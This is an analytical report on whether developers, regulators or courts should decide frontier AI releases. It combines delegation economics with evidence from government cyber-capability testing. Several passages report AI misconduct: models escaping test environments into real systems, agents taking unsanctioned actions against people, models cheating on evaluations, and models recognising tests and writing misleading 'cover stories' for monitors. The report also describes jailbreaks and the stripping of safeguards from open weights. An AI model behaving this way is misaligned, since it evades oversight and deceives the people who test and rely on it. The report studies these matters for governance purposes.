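# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model is released when its misuse harms outsiders

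## What is being decided, and who knows what and bears what?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, reports that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so few companies build them. Unless a law provides otherwise, the company that built the model, called the developer, decides whether to release it, which means making it available for use, and in what form.

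Many uses of a frontier AI model are valuable, and most of the rest are harmless. But a model that can help an engineer find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software can also help a criminal find the flaw and break in. Such misuse, meaning harmful use by a person rather than a fault in the model, often hurts outsiders, who neither make the model nor use it. The hospital's patients had no say in the release and may have gained nothing from it. The developer knows more than anyone else about what the model can do and profits from releasing it, but bears little of the loss if someone uses it to harm others. Should the developer still decide whether to release it, or should a regulator or a court? The answer depends partly on the kind of release, because some kinds are much easier to reverse than others.

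### Forms of release

A model can be released to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. Four forms are enough to discuss who should decide: use inside the company, access for chosen partners, a public service, and downloadable weights.

A company can use a new model itself before anyone else does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this practice of internal deployment, argues that the most advanced systems will first appear inside companies. It also found that in most of the legal texts it examined, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Although internal use is easy to stop, it is hard for outsiders to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that it produces none of the user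 reports, outside analysis and press coverage that follow a public release, so a regulator cannot independently establish which systems exist or what they can do. Keeping a model internal also doesn't make it safe. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that a spokesperson for the AI developer Anthropic conceded this to Axios, at a time when staff at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

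The company can also give selected partners access, such as research groups or business customers. If the partners use the model through the company's own servers, the company can revoke their access. If they receive a copy, the company has to trust them not to share it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023).

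Most people use AI models through a service open to the public, either a chat application or an interface that lets other software send requests. The model stays on the company's machines, so the company can filter requests, look for patterns of abuse, ban customers, fix faults and withdraw the model. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version.

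*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with another OpenAI release, gpt-oss-120b. This is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. It was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall the copies. A hosting website can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a motivated person can still find the model elsewhere or keep a private copy. Anyone who has the weights can also switch off external filters and retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the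 model or trace an attack to its source, a loss that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the main misuse risks.

Open weights also have benefits. They let poorer institutions study and adapt models they could never have trained, and let users keep sensitive data on their own computers. The largest open models also take expertise and powerful hardware to run, so the *Framework* attributes their misuse risk mainly to well-resourced attackers. But a developer still cannot take the weights back after releasing them, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts so much emphasis on what happens before release.

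"Reversible" needs some care even for a hosted service. Withdrawal stops further use. It does not return what a thief took the week before.

### Harm to others, and knowledge that others lack

Economists call harm that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include cybersecurity among the externalities of AI and observe that those who generate its social harms are generally not those who suffer them. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore release a model whenever it expects a net gain, whatever happens to outsiders. Competition adds to the pressure to release, since a company that holds a model back for further tests may lose customers to one that does not.

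If everybody knew the size of the harm, well-known remedies would be available. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm, so that the company faces the full cost of what it does. Ronald Coase argued that the two sides could bargain. If the harm to the neighbours exceeds the company's profit, the neighbours can pay the company to stop, leaving both sides better off.

Private information, meaning facts that one party has and others lack, is also manageable when it is the only problem. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays undisclosed. But every business knows things that officials do not. Friedrich Hayek based his 1945 case against central planning on this. He argued that knowledge of particular circumstances is scattered among many people and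 no central board could gather it all, so the people on the spot should decide. His argument is sound as long as those people also bear the consequences.

When both conditions hold, each remedy lacks something it depends on. The tax has to match the expected harm, which only the developer can estimate well. Leaving the decision to whoever knows most works only if that person has reason to care about the harm.

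Bargaining can also fail when one side does not know the other's costs. Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, gives the example of a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's apple trees. (The externality here is a benefit, but the same logic applies to a harm.) The apple-grower would like more bees but does not know what an extra one costs the beekeeper. Offering the full value of the extra pollination would secure every worthwhile deal but leave the grower with no gain, so a rational grower offers somewhat less. If the beekeeper's cost falls between the offer and the full value, the deal fails even though both could have profited. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, had pairs of people bargain in a laboratory. When information was private, they found significantly more inefficiency than when both sides had all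 of it, and many negotiations broke down altogether.

Maskin attributes this result in the orchard to market power combined with incomplete information, not to the externality, and the same thing would happen with an ordinary good that had one buyer. With many beekeepers and many growers, private contracts come close to the efficient result, provided the government stops people from enjoying the benefit without paying. That offers little reassurance about frontier models, because each model has a single developer, and any one of the millions of outsiders would do best to let the others pay for restraint.

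*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) applies this argument to AI in a formal model. Without regulation, only the developer's expectation of harm to third parties affects release, not the public's. A corrective tax does not produce the best outcome, because the regulator cannot observe the developer's expectation. Two assumptions limit where these results apply. The model assumes that the developer is more optimistic than society, which is different from being better informed. It also assumes that an early release is fully reversible, which fits a hosted service but not open weights.

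### Moving the decision or moving the information

Besides the developer, the main candidates to decide are a regulator and a court. A regulator, meaning a public authority with expert staff, could have the power to permit a release beforehand, end it afterwards, or both. A court could make the developer pay for harm that has occurred or, in some circumstances, forbid the release in advance.

The choice among them is partly a choice about where knowledge should go. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, start from the premise that decisions go better when the person who makes them has the relevant knowledge. One can either give the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide or give that right to whoever has the knowledge. The second option creates what they call the control problem, which is how to get a self-interested decision-maker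 to serve a purpose larger than their own.

The developer of an AI model already has both the knowledge and the power to decide on its release. The remaining problem is control, because the developer's aims differ from those of the outsiders who could be harmed. Giving the decision to a regulator addresses that difference but separates the decision from the knowledge. A duty to disclose gives the knowledge to an authority or the public, and can leave the decision with the developer. A government can also do both by requiring the developer to give its test results to the authority that will rule on the release.

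Knowledge is hard to transfer. Jensen and Meckling count it as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book is not enough. Likewise, an official who receives a thousand pages of test results may not understand them well enough to act on them. It is also hard to tell in advance which detail will be critical, so the sender has to pass on a lot of material that nobody will use. These difficulties arise even between people who want to cooperate. A developer that expects its disclosures to block a profitable release also has a reason not to cooperate.

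### A numerical example

We can score any arrangement on the same scale using an invented example. Its numbers don't estimate any real model, and the units are arbitrary.

A developer has finished a model, and someone must decide, once, whether to release it. Release earns the developer 10 and gives users benefits worth 20 beyond what they pay. Serious misuse, if it happens, costs outsiders 100. Its likelihood depends on whether the model is low, medium or high risk. Everyone knows how common each kind is, but only the developer knows which kind it has built.

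| Kind of model | How common | Probability of serious misuse | Gain to developer and users | Expected harm to outsiders | Net social value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.5 | 0.05 | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| Medium risk | 0.3 | 0.25 | 30 | 25 | +5 |
| High risk | 0.2 | 0.60 | 30 | 60 | −30 |

The expected harm is the probability of misuse times 100, and the net value is 30 minus that. The 100 is only the damage beyond what attackers could already do with existing models and tools, since harm that would have happened anyway is no reason to hold a model back. The example assumes, in developers' favor, that they know the probability exactly, but Bengio and colleagues stress that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in the world.

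The first case is a decision-maker who knows which kind of model it is and counts everyone's gains and losses equally. This decision-maker releases a model whenever the expected harm is below 30, which means the probability of misuse is below 0.30. That releases the low-risk and medium-risk models and withholds the high-risk one, which is worth 0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 14.0 on average. Economists call this outcome the first best, and no arrangement can improve on it.

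A developer that knows which kind of model it has but bears none of the harm earns 10 from release in every case, so it releases every time. The average value is then 14.0 − 0.2 × 30 = 8.0. The average value is also 8.0 under a public-spirited decision-maker who knows only how common each kind of model is. The average probability of misuse is 0.22, so the average harm is 22. That is less than the benefit of 30, so releasing everything looks better to this decision-maker than releasing nothing.

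Coase's bargain can do worse than either. Suppose the outsiders organised and, with the users absent from the talks, offered the developer 11 to withhold the model. The developer would accept whichever model it had built, because 11 is more than the 10 it would gain from release. The outsiders would willingly pay, because release costs them 22 on average. The model would never be released, and the social value would be 0 because the payment only transfers money. If the outsiders knew which kind of model they faced, they would allow the low-risk one and pay only to stop the other two, for an average social value of 12.5. The remaining 1.5 would be lost because they would block the medium-risk model without counting the users' benefit of 20.

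The first best exceeds the unregulated outcome by 6.0. This gap comes entirely from the high-risk model, which occurs one time in five and reduces total value by 30 when released. A better arrangement has to recover more of this gap than it loses on the models worth releasing.

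## How much do developers know that outsiders cannot find out?

The numerical example gives each model a single probability of serious misuse and assumes that only the developer knows it. Nobody can measure that probability directly. It depends on what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, how customers use it, and how much damage attackers could do with it. A developer can know much more than outsiders about one of these factors and less about another.

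Outsiders also differ in how much they know. A government institute that tests a model before release may know nearly as much as the developer about some things, while a newspaper reader knows almost nothing. In the example, a decision-maker who could tell only whether the probability is above or below 0.30 would still reach the first best of 14.0. An information gap matters when it could make the decision-maker misjudge which side of 0.30 the probability is on.

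### What the model can do

Governments already test frontier models, sometimes before the public can use them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does it in the United States. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased leading models.

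One well-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI tested it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

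People without special access could also get fairly close. In June the research group Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find. Its paper *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a known weakness. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some commentators had considered its equal, was about 3 months ahead.

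Mythos Preview's ability to find weaknesses was harder to judge. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The model may have caused that rise, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors and was better at judging the severity of flaws, but that its advance in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear.

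A controlled comparison of old and new models would settle whether the new ones are better at finding flaws. The closest evidence Epoch AI could cite was a benchmark that Anthropic keeps private, on which Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time and the publicly available Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time. That test mixes finding flaws with exploiting them. Anthropic therefore knew something that outsiders could not check. But outsiders could see the larger change, the jump in exploit writing, from published scores, though some of those scores came from the developers themselves.

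Outside tests can also correct a developer's claims. The Chinese company Z.ai described its open-weight model GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test. Z.ai had published no hacking results, but CAISI found that the model scored 21.4% on a benchmark of exploit writing, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

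Testers have their own leanings, though. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI also rated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lower than its developer did, and saw a widening gap between the US and China. An independent index showed a fairly steady gap, and the article suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

The GLM-5.2 assessment came out about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, too late to affect the release. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out after the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched the model on July 16 and before it released the weights, which it had planned to do by July 27. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports. It produced no full exploits on a set of 41 tasks, while the leading US models produced 20, according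 to The Decoder. Moonshot went on to release the weights, but a decision-maker could have used the results before then.

### What testers lack

AISI stopped each attempt at its simulated attack after 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that, in general, raising the cap changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The study covered seven benchmarks and found that newer models gain most from a larger token budget, The Decoder reports. A capped test therefore gives a minimum estimate of a model's ability, and it probably understates the newest models most, which are the ones awaiting a release decision.

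Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Epoch AI found that some early evaluations of Mythos Preview had used an internal checkpoint, a snapshot of the unfinished model, that was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners. That explains part of the dispute over whether the model was better than GPT-5.5. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, on industrial control systems. The partners' version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

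Safeguards can hide ability too, because a model that refuses a task scores nothing on it. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. But in the tests CAISI published alongside its GLM-5.2 results, the US models kept the refusals they had learned in training and lacked only their external filters. CAISI also did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its refusals, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. The refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's results on exploit writing, since it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards.

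Testers also lack the developer's internal records and enough staff. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how safety staff and budgets at public institutions do not grow as fast as private AI research.

Developers know only modestly more than outsiders about a model's capabilities once competent outside testers have the finished model, enough computing power and a version without safeguards. The gap is wider when any of these is missing, but it shrinks with time. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, so within months anybody can study a model of similar strength.

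### What developers do not know either

A developer can also be wrong or unsure about its own model, even though it has the fullest access to it. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that people may find new ways to enhance a model after its release. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model's hacking capabilities had reached a danger threshold called "critical" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Some weeks later, on September 1, it said that Astra had reached the threshold (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

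The same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Government testers at AISI also discovered, during a routine test of their own, that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

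Forecasts have also underestimated progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking ability of frontier models was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Some of a model's capabilities become clear only when skilled people use it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that AI-powered hacking may depend less on full autonomy than on how well people direct the models and check their output. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos Preview on their own software, reported that the model had chained minor bugs together into serious exploits. A developer can try to anticipate such uses, but its customers have far more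 people experimenting with the model.

Test scores can also mislead whoever runs the test. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in its hacking exercises, meaning the use of shortcuts or forbidden actions instead of the intended solution. All five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and the automated monitor may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that when AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Because cheating can make a model look more capable than it is and a capped budget makes it look less capable, testers may not know whether a score is too high or too low.

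A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI put an AI agent in a sealed-off environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, though the experiment did not show that this changed its behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document that reports the model's safety tests, described more signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, cites unnamed sources who describe hidden reasoning in the most advanced internal models, or a misleading "cover story" written for the people monitoring them.

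If a model acts more safely in tests than in use, the developer's own test results are as doubtful as everyone else's, though the developer can compare them with logs of ordinary use once those exist. In the example, if the developer could not tell a medium-risk model from a high-risk one, it would have little useful to disclose, and nobody could make a fully informed decision.

### How well the safeguards hold

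The developer designed the safeguards and knows how they work, but the people who know most about breaking them often work elsewhere. AISI found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in every frontier model it had tested by the end of 2025. Some of the newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The trade association techUK notes that AISI found protection varied substantially between developers and between types of misuse. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

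CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much a model's results depend on what it is asked. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, but it helped write exploits when the request didn't state a malicious purpose. Someone who saw only the refusals would think the safeguards were fairly strong. Z.ai had published neither kind of result.

For a hosted model, the developer still knows more than outsiders about its filters, what they have caught and which weaknesses it has fixed. Skilled testers can find out much of the rest, and they sometimes find weaknesses the developer missed. For an open-weight model there is less to know, since users can remove the safeguards altogether.

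The public can find out less than the official testers. techUK (2024) reported that AISI planned to keep its detailed results and methods unpublished to prevent people from using them to manipulate the tests. AISI has since published a good deal about its hacking tests, but publishing how to defeat a safeguard would also help attackers. A government may therefore know how weak a safeguard is but be unable to give the public useful details.

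### How customers use the model

Developers have the largest advantage over outsiders in knowing how a model is used. A company that hosts its model can see what customers ask for and what the model returns, while outsiders have to infer use from public evidence. AISI, for example, developed a monitoring method and applied it to 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks agents perform. Such a survey can show broad patterns, but it cannot show that a particular customer has been probing a hospital's network.

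Even the developer can see what users ask for but not why they ask. A security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same thing in the same words. CAISI had to state malicious purposes in its test requests because so many hacking tasks have legitimate uses. The developer also can't see what customers do with an answer outside the service, or what they ask a competitor's model.

Before release, the developer cannot observe public use of a model, so it can only extrapolate from earlier models and from how its staff and partners use the new one. Knowing more than outsiders about how people use its models thermatters less for deciding whether to permit a release than for deciding whether to end one. By then, the developer's usage logs may hold the best evidence of harm that anyone has, though it has no such logs for open-weight models.

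### How much damage attackers could do

The danger a model adds depends on who wants to attack, what they can already do without it, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Developers have no special knowledge of these things, while governments have intelligence services, police and reports from past victims. NIST's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments and bring in experts from across the government, so evaluators can combine test results with secret intelligence about attackers. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking capabilities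 away from malicious users.

Targets know their own defences, and they don't always agree with officials. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, while governments were meeting banks to assess the danger, people who worked in cybersecurity took a calmer view. Their view deserves some weight, but only selected organisations had the model, so a quiet month is little evidence of what a wider release would have done. Epoch AI thought that if the model were widely available, defenders would have to patch software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

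AISI's official tests also left open whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI could conclude only that the model was able to attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

The developer probably has less of this knowledge than the government, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Combining the pieces is difficult even within a government. GovInsider describes British security-clearance rules that can prevent experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing technical knowledge in classified settings. The example is therefore generous to developers, because a developer would have to know a good deal about attackers and targets, as well as about its model, to tell a 0.25 probability of serious misuse from a 0.60 one.

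### Models that outsiders have not seen

Most of the evidence that outsiders can catch up comes from models that somebody outside the company could use, and the most capable models may not be among them. In November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

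The article's sources are anonymous, and it gives no measurements of how large the difference is. The sources also worry that executives will put profit before safety, which may have affected what they chose to tell. But public evidence supports the basic claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

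When a model is used only inside the company that developed it, the developer knows more than outsiders about its capabilities, safeguards and use, because no one else has a copy or uses it. Outsiders can learn more if the developer gives them access, as developers have for some of CAISI's tests. NIST's announcement does not name the unreleased models involved, so the public cannot tell how many of the most advanced internal models CAISI has seen. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had a "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work and which it did not plan to release. Officials can ask to test a model only if they know it exists, and the public learned of Model 2 from Anthropic.

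## When does it make sense to let developers decide?

Organisations often delegate decisions to people who know more than they do but want something slightly different. A chief executive might let a regional manager set prices because the manager understands the local market, despite knowing that the manager would also like a bigger department. Economists call this delegation, with the chief executive as the principal and the manager as the agent. In 1977, Bengt Holmström posed the general problem of how much discretion a principal should give an agent who will use it to bias the decision in their own favour, as Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*.

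With frontier AI models, society is the principal and the developer is the agent. Nobody really delegated the release decision to developers, but one can still ask whether society would leave it with them if it had the choice.

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal who cannot reward or fine an agent for its choices. The principal can only fix a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks the one it prefers. The set may contain every decision (full discretion), a single decision (an order), or a range with a limit. One of the paper's applications is the regulation of a monopolist that knows more than its regulator. A price ceiling is a familiar rule of this kind, since the company can charge what it likes below the ceiling.

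### The standard case

Suppose we measure the breadth of a release from 0, where nobody outside the company uses the model, to 1, where anyone can download its weights. Partner access and a public service lie in between. Each model has an ideal (first-best) breadth, which is lower for more dangerous models. Only the developer knows this ideal. Everyone else considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely.

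The loss from missing the ideal is the square of the distance from it, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad. The developer wants a release broader than the ideal by a fixed amount, b. If b is 0.1 and the ideal is 0.4, the developer wants 0.5.

A regulator who decides without information should choose 0.5, the middle of the range. The average loss is then 1/12, or 0.083. If the developer decides, it misses the ideal by b every time, so the loss is b², or 0.010.

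The regulator could also ask the developer for advice and then decide. This advice is cheap talk, meaning that the developer can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. If the regulator believed every report, a developer whose model had an ideal breadth of 0.4 would report 0.5. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would soon report 0.6 to get 0.5. Precise figures would become uninformative, but *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the developer can still credibly reveal which of several intervals contains the ideal breadth.

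When b is 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, because N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The developer therefore says, in effect, either "keep it narrow" or "release it widely", with the dividing line at 0.3. The regulator chooses 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, after the first message and 0.65, the middle of the upper interval, after the second. A developer whose model is exactly on the line would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it gains nothing by switching messages. With N distinguishable messages, the average loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which is 0.031 when N is 2 and b is 0.1.

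A regulator who keeps the decision therefore loses three times as much as one who delegates it, even though the regulator is unbiased and the developer is not. The developer's bias shifts the decision by only 0.1, whereas a regulator who rightly distrusts the developer's advice can't use most of what the developer knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegating is better than keeping the decision and taking advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Passing the advice through a neutral mediator barely helps. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proved that the loss is still at least b(1 − b)/3 when mediated advice is non-binding, which is 0.030 for the developer's bias of b = 0.1.

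The regulator can do slightly better than full discretion by letting the developer choose freely up to a cap of 1 − b, here 0.9. The cap matters only when the ideal is above 0.8, because the developer then wants more than 0.9. In that range the ideal averages 0.9, so the cap is the best single guess. It reduces the loss to about 0.0087, and Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other binding rule does better, even one that leaves part of the decision to chance.

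The table gives the losses for larger values of b.

| Gap between developer and society (b) | Regulator decides without information | Regulator decides on advice | Developer decides | Developer decides below the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 (cap at 0.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap at 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (cap at 0.7) |
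| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 (cap at 0.5) |

Once b reaches about 0.29, giving the developer full discretion is worse than having an uninformed regulator decide. Discretion under a cap remains worthwhile until b reaches 0.5. At that point, the best cap is also 0.5, which is the level an uninformed regulator would choose, and the developer always goes up to the cap.

### Why large harm reverses the result

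The gap b comes from the harm that the developer ignores. Suppose every extra unit of breadth costs outsiders the same amount, h, measured in the same units as the losses. If the developer stops short of its own favourite breadth by a distance d, it loses d², and a little more restraint costs it 2d per unit. Society wants the developer to hold back until that cost equals the harm avoided, which happens when d is h/2. So b is half of h, and doubling the harm doubles the gap. (Benefits to users that the developer cannot charge for work in the other direction. If they were large enough, the developer would release too little.)

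The case for discretion also depends on how uncertain the regulator is. In the standard case, full discretion beats an uninformed decision by the regulator when b is smaller than the standard deviation of the ideal breadth, which is 0.29. If outside tests halved the possible range, the standard deviation would fall to 0.14, and full discretion would no longer beat the regulator's decision for a developer with a b of 0.2. Better government testing therefore weakens the argument for leaving the decision to developers, even if their conduct stays the same.

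The standard case assumes that a developer always wants too broad a release but still wants a narrower one when the model is more dangerous. The second part of this assumption favors developers. In the numerical example, however, the developer gains equally from releasing any of the three kinds of model, so its advice is worthless. Letting it decide does no better than an uninformed decision made in the public interest, since both average 8.0.

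That tie depends on the size of the harm. If serious misuse did 50 in harm to outsiders instead of 100, even the high-risk model would have a net value of zero, and releasing everything, as the developer does, would be the first best. If the harm were 300, only the low-risk model would be worth releasing. The first best would be 7.5, and an uninformed regulator would withhold every model and get 0. The developer would still release everything, for an average of −36. A private company can therefore be the right decision-maker for a model that might increase spam but the wrong one for a model that might shut down hospitals, even if it knows as much about one as the other.

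The size of the conflict also affects whether a regulator should keep a veto. Dessein found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict is extreme. That is sometimes a good reason for managers to give up a veto over their staff, but it is a much weaker reason for a regulator to give up a veto over a developer whose mistakes could cost other people many times the developer's profit.

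### When interests conflict only over dangerous models

Dessein's comparison assumes that everyone knows how far the agent's wishes differ from the principal's. With AI models, that difference may depend on what only the developer knows, since developer and society agree about a harmless model but disagree about a dangerous one. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that either advice or delegation can then work better, and they tested the choice in a laboratory.

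In an experiment at the University of Amsterdam, 466 participants played the role of manager or worker. In each round, a manager and a worker faced one of four situations, and only the worker knew which. In three of them, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's favourite project paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's favourite paid the worker 120 and the manager 10, and a compromise paid each 80. The researchers varied the probability of this fourth situation from 25% to 60%. In some rounds, the manager had to let the worker choose but could rule out projects. In others, the manager chose after receiving a message from the worker.

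When the probability of conflict was 25%, managers who had to delegate left all three projects open 66% of the time. That fell to 14% at a probability of 40% and 13% at 60%. The direction matches the theory, but managers gave workers more choice than was best for their own earnings. At 60%, they would have earned most by leaving the worker a single project, but they did so in only 42% of cases.

When managers kept the decision, workers almost always told the truth if their interests agreed with the managers' and distorted it if they conflicted. Workers' messages were more informative overall than the simplest version of the theory predicts, and managers who could choose often preferred getting advice to delegating the decision. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may be enough to make honesty worthwhile for workers when interests agree.

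That pattern is not reassuring for decisions about AI. A developer could have an excellent record of accurate statements because most of its models are fairly safe, and still mislead everyone about an unsafe one. In the numerical example, the two sides would disagree about only one model in five, but that model causes the whole loss. Participants in the experiment earned only 20 to 26 euros on average. A company deciding on a flagship product has more to gain from a misleading statement, though it also has more to lose if someone exposes it.

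### Several developers

Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability. All five care only about the public good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases its model.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. A group's average opinion may be quite accurate, but when any member can act alone, the most optimistic member determines what happens. This can occur even if nobody is selfish and the group has no general bias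 towards optimism. The curse is worse when nobody can undo the action, as with the release of open weights.

Having several developers does little to protect society against excessive optimism, but it protects well against excessive caution. If the model is worth releasing and each of five independent developers has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that nobody releases it is 1 in 100,000.

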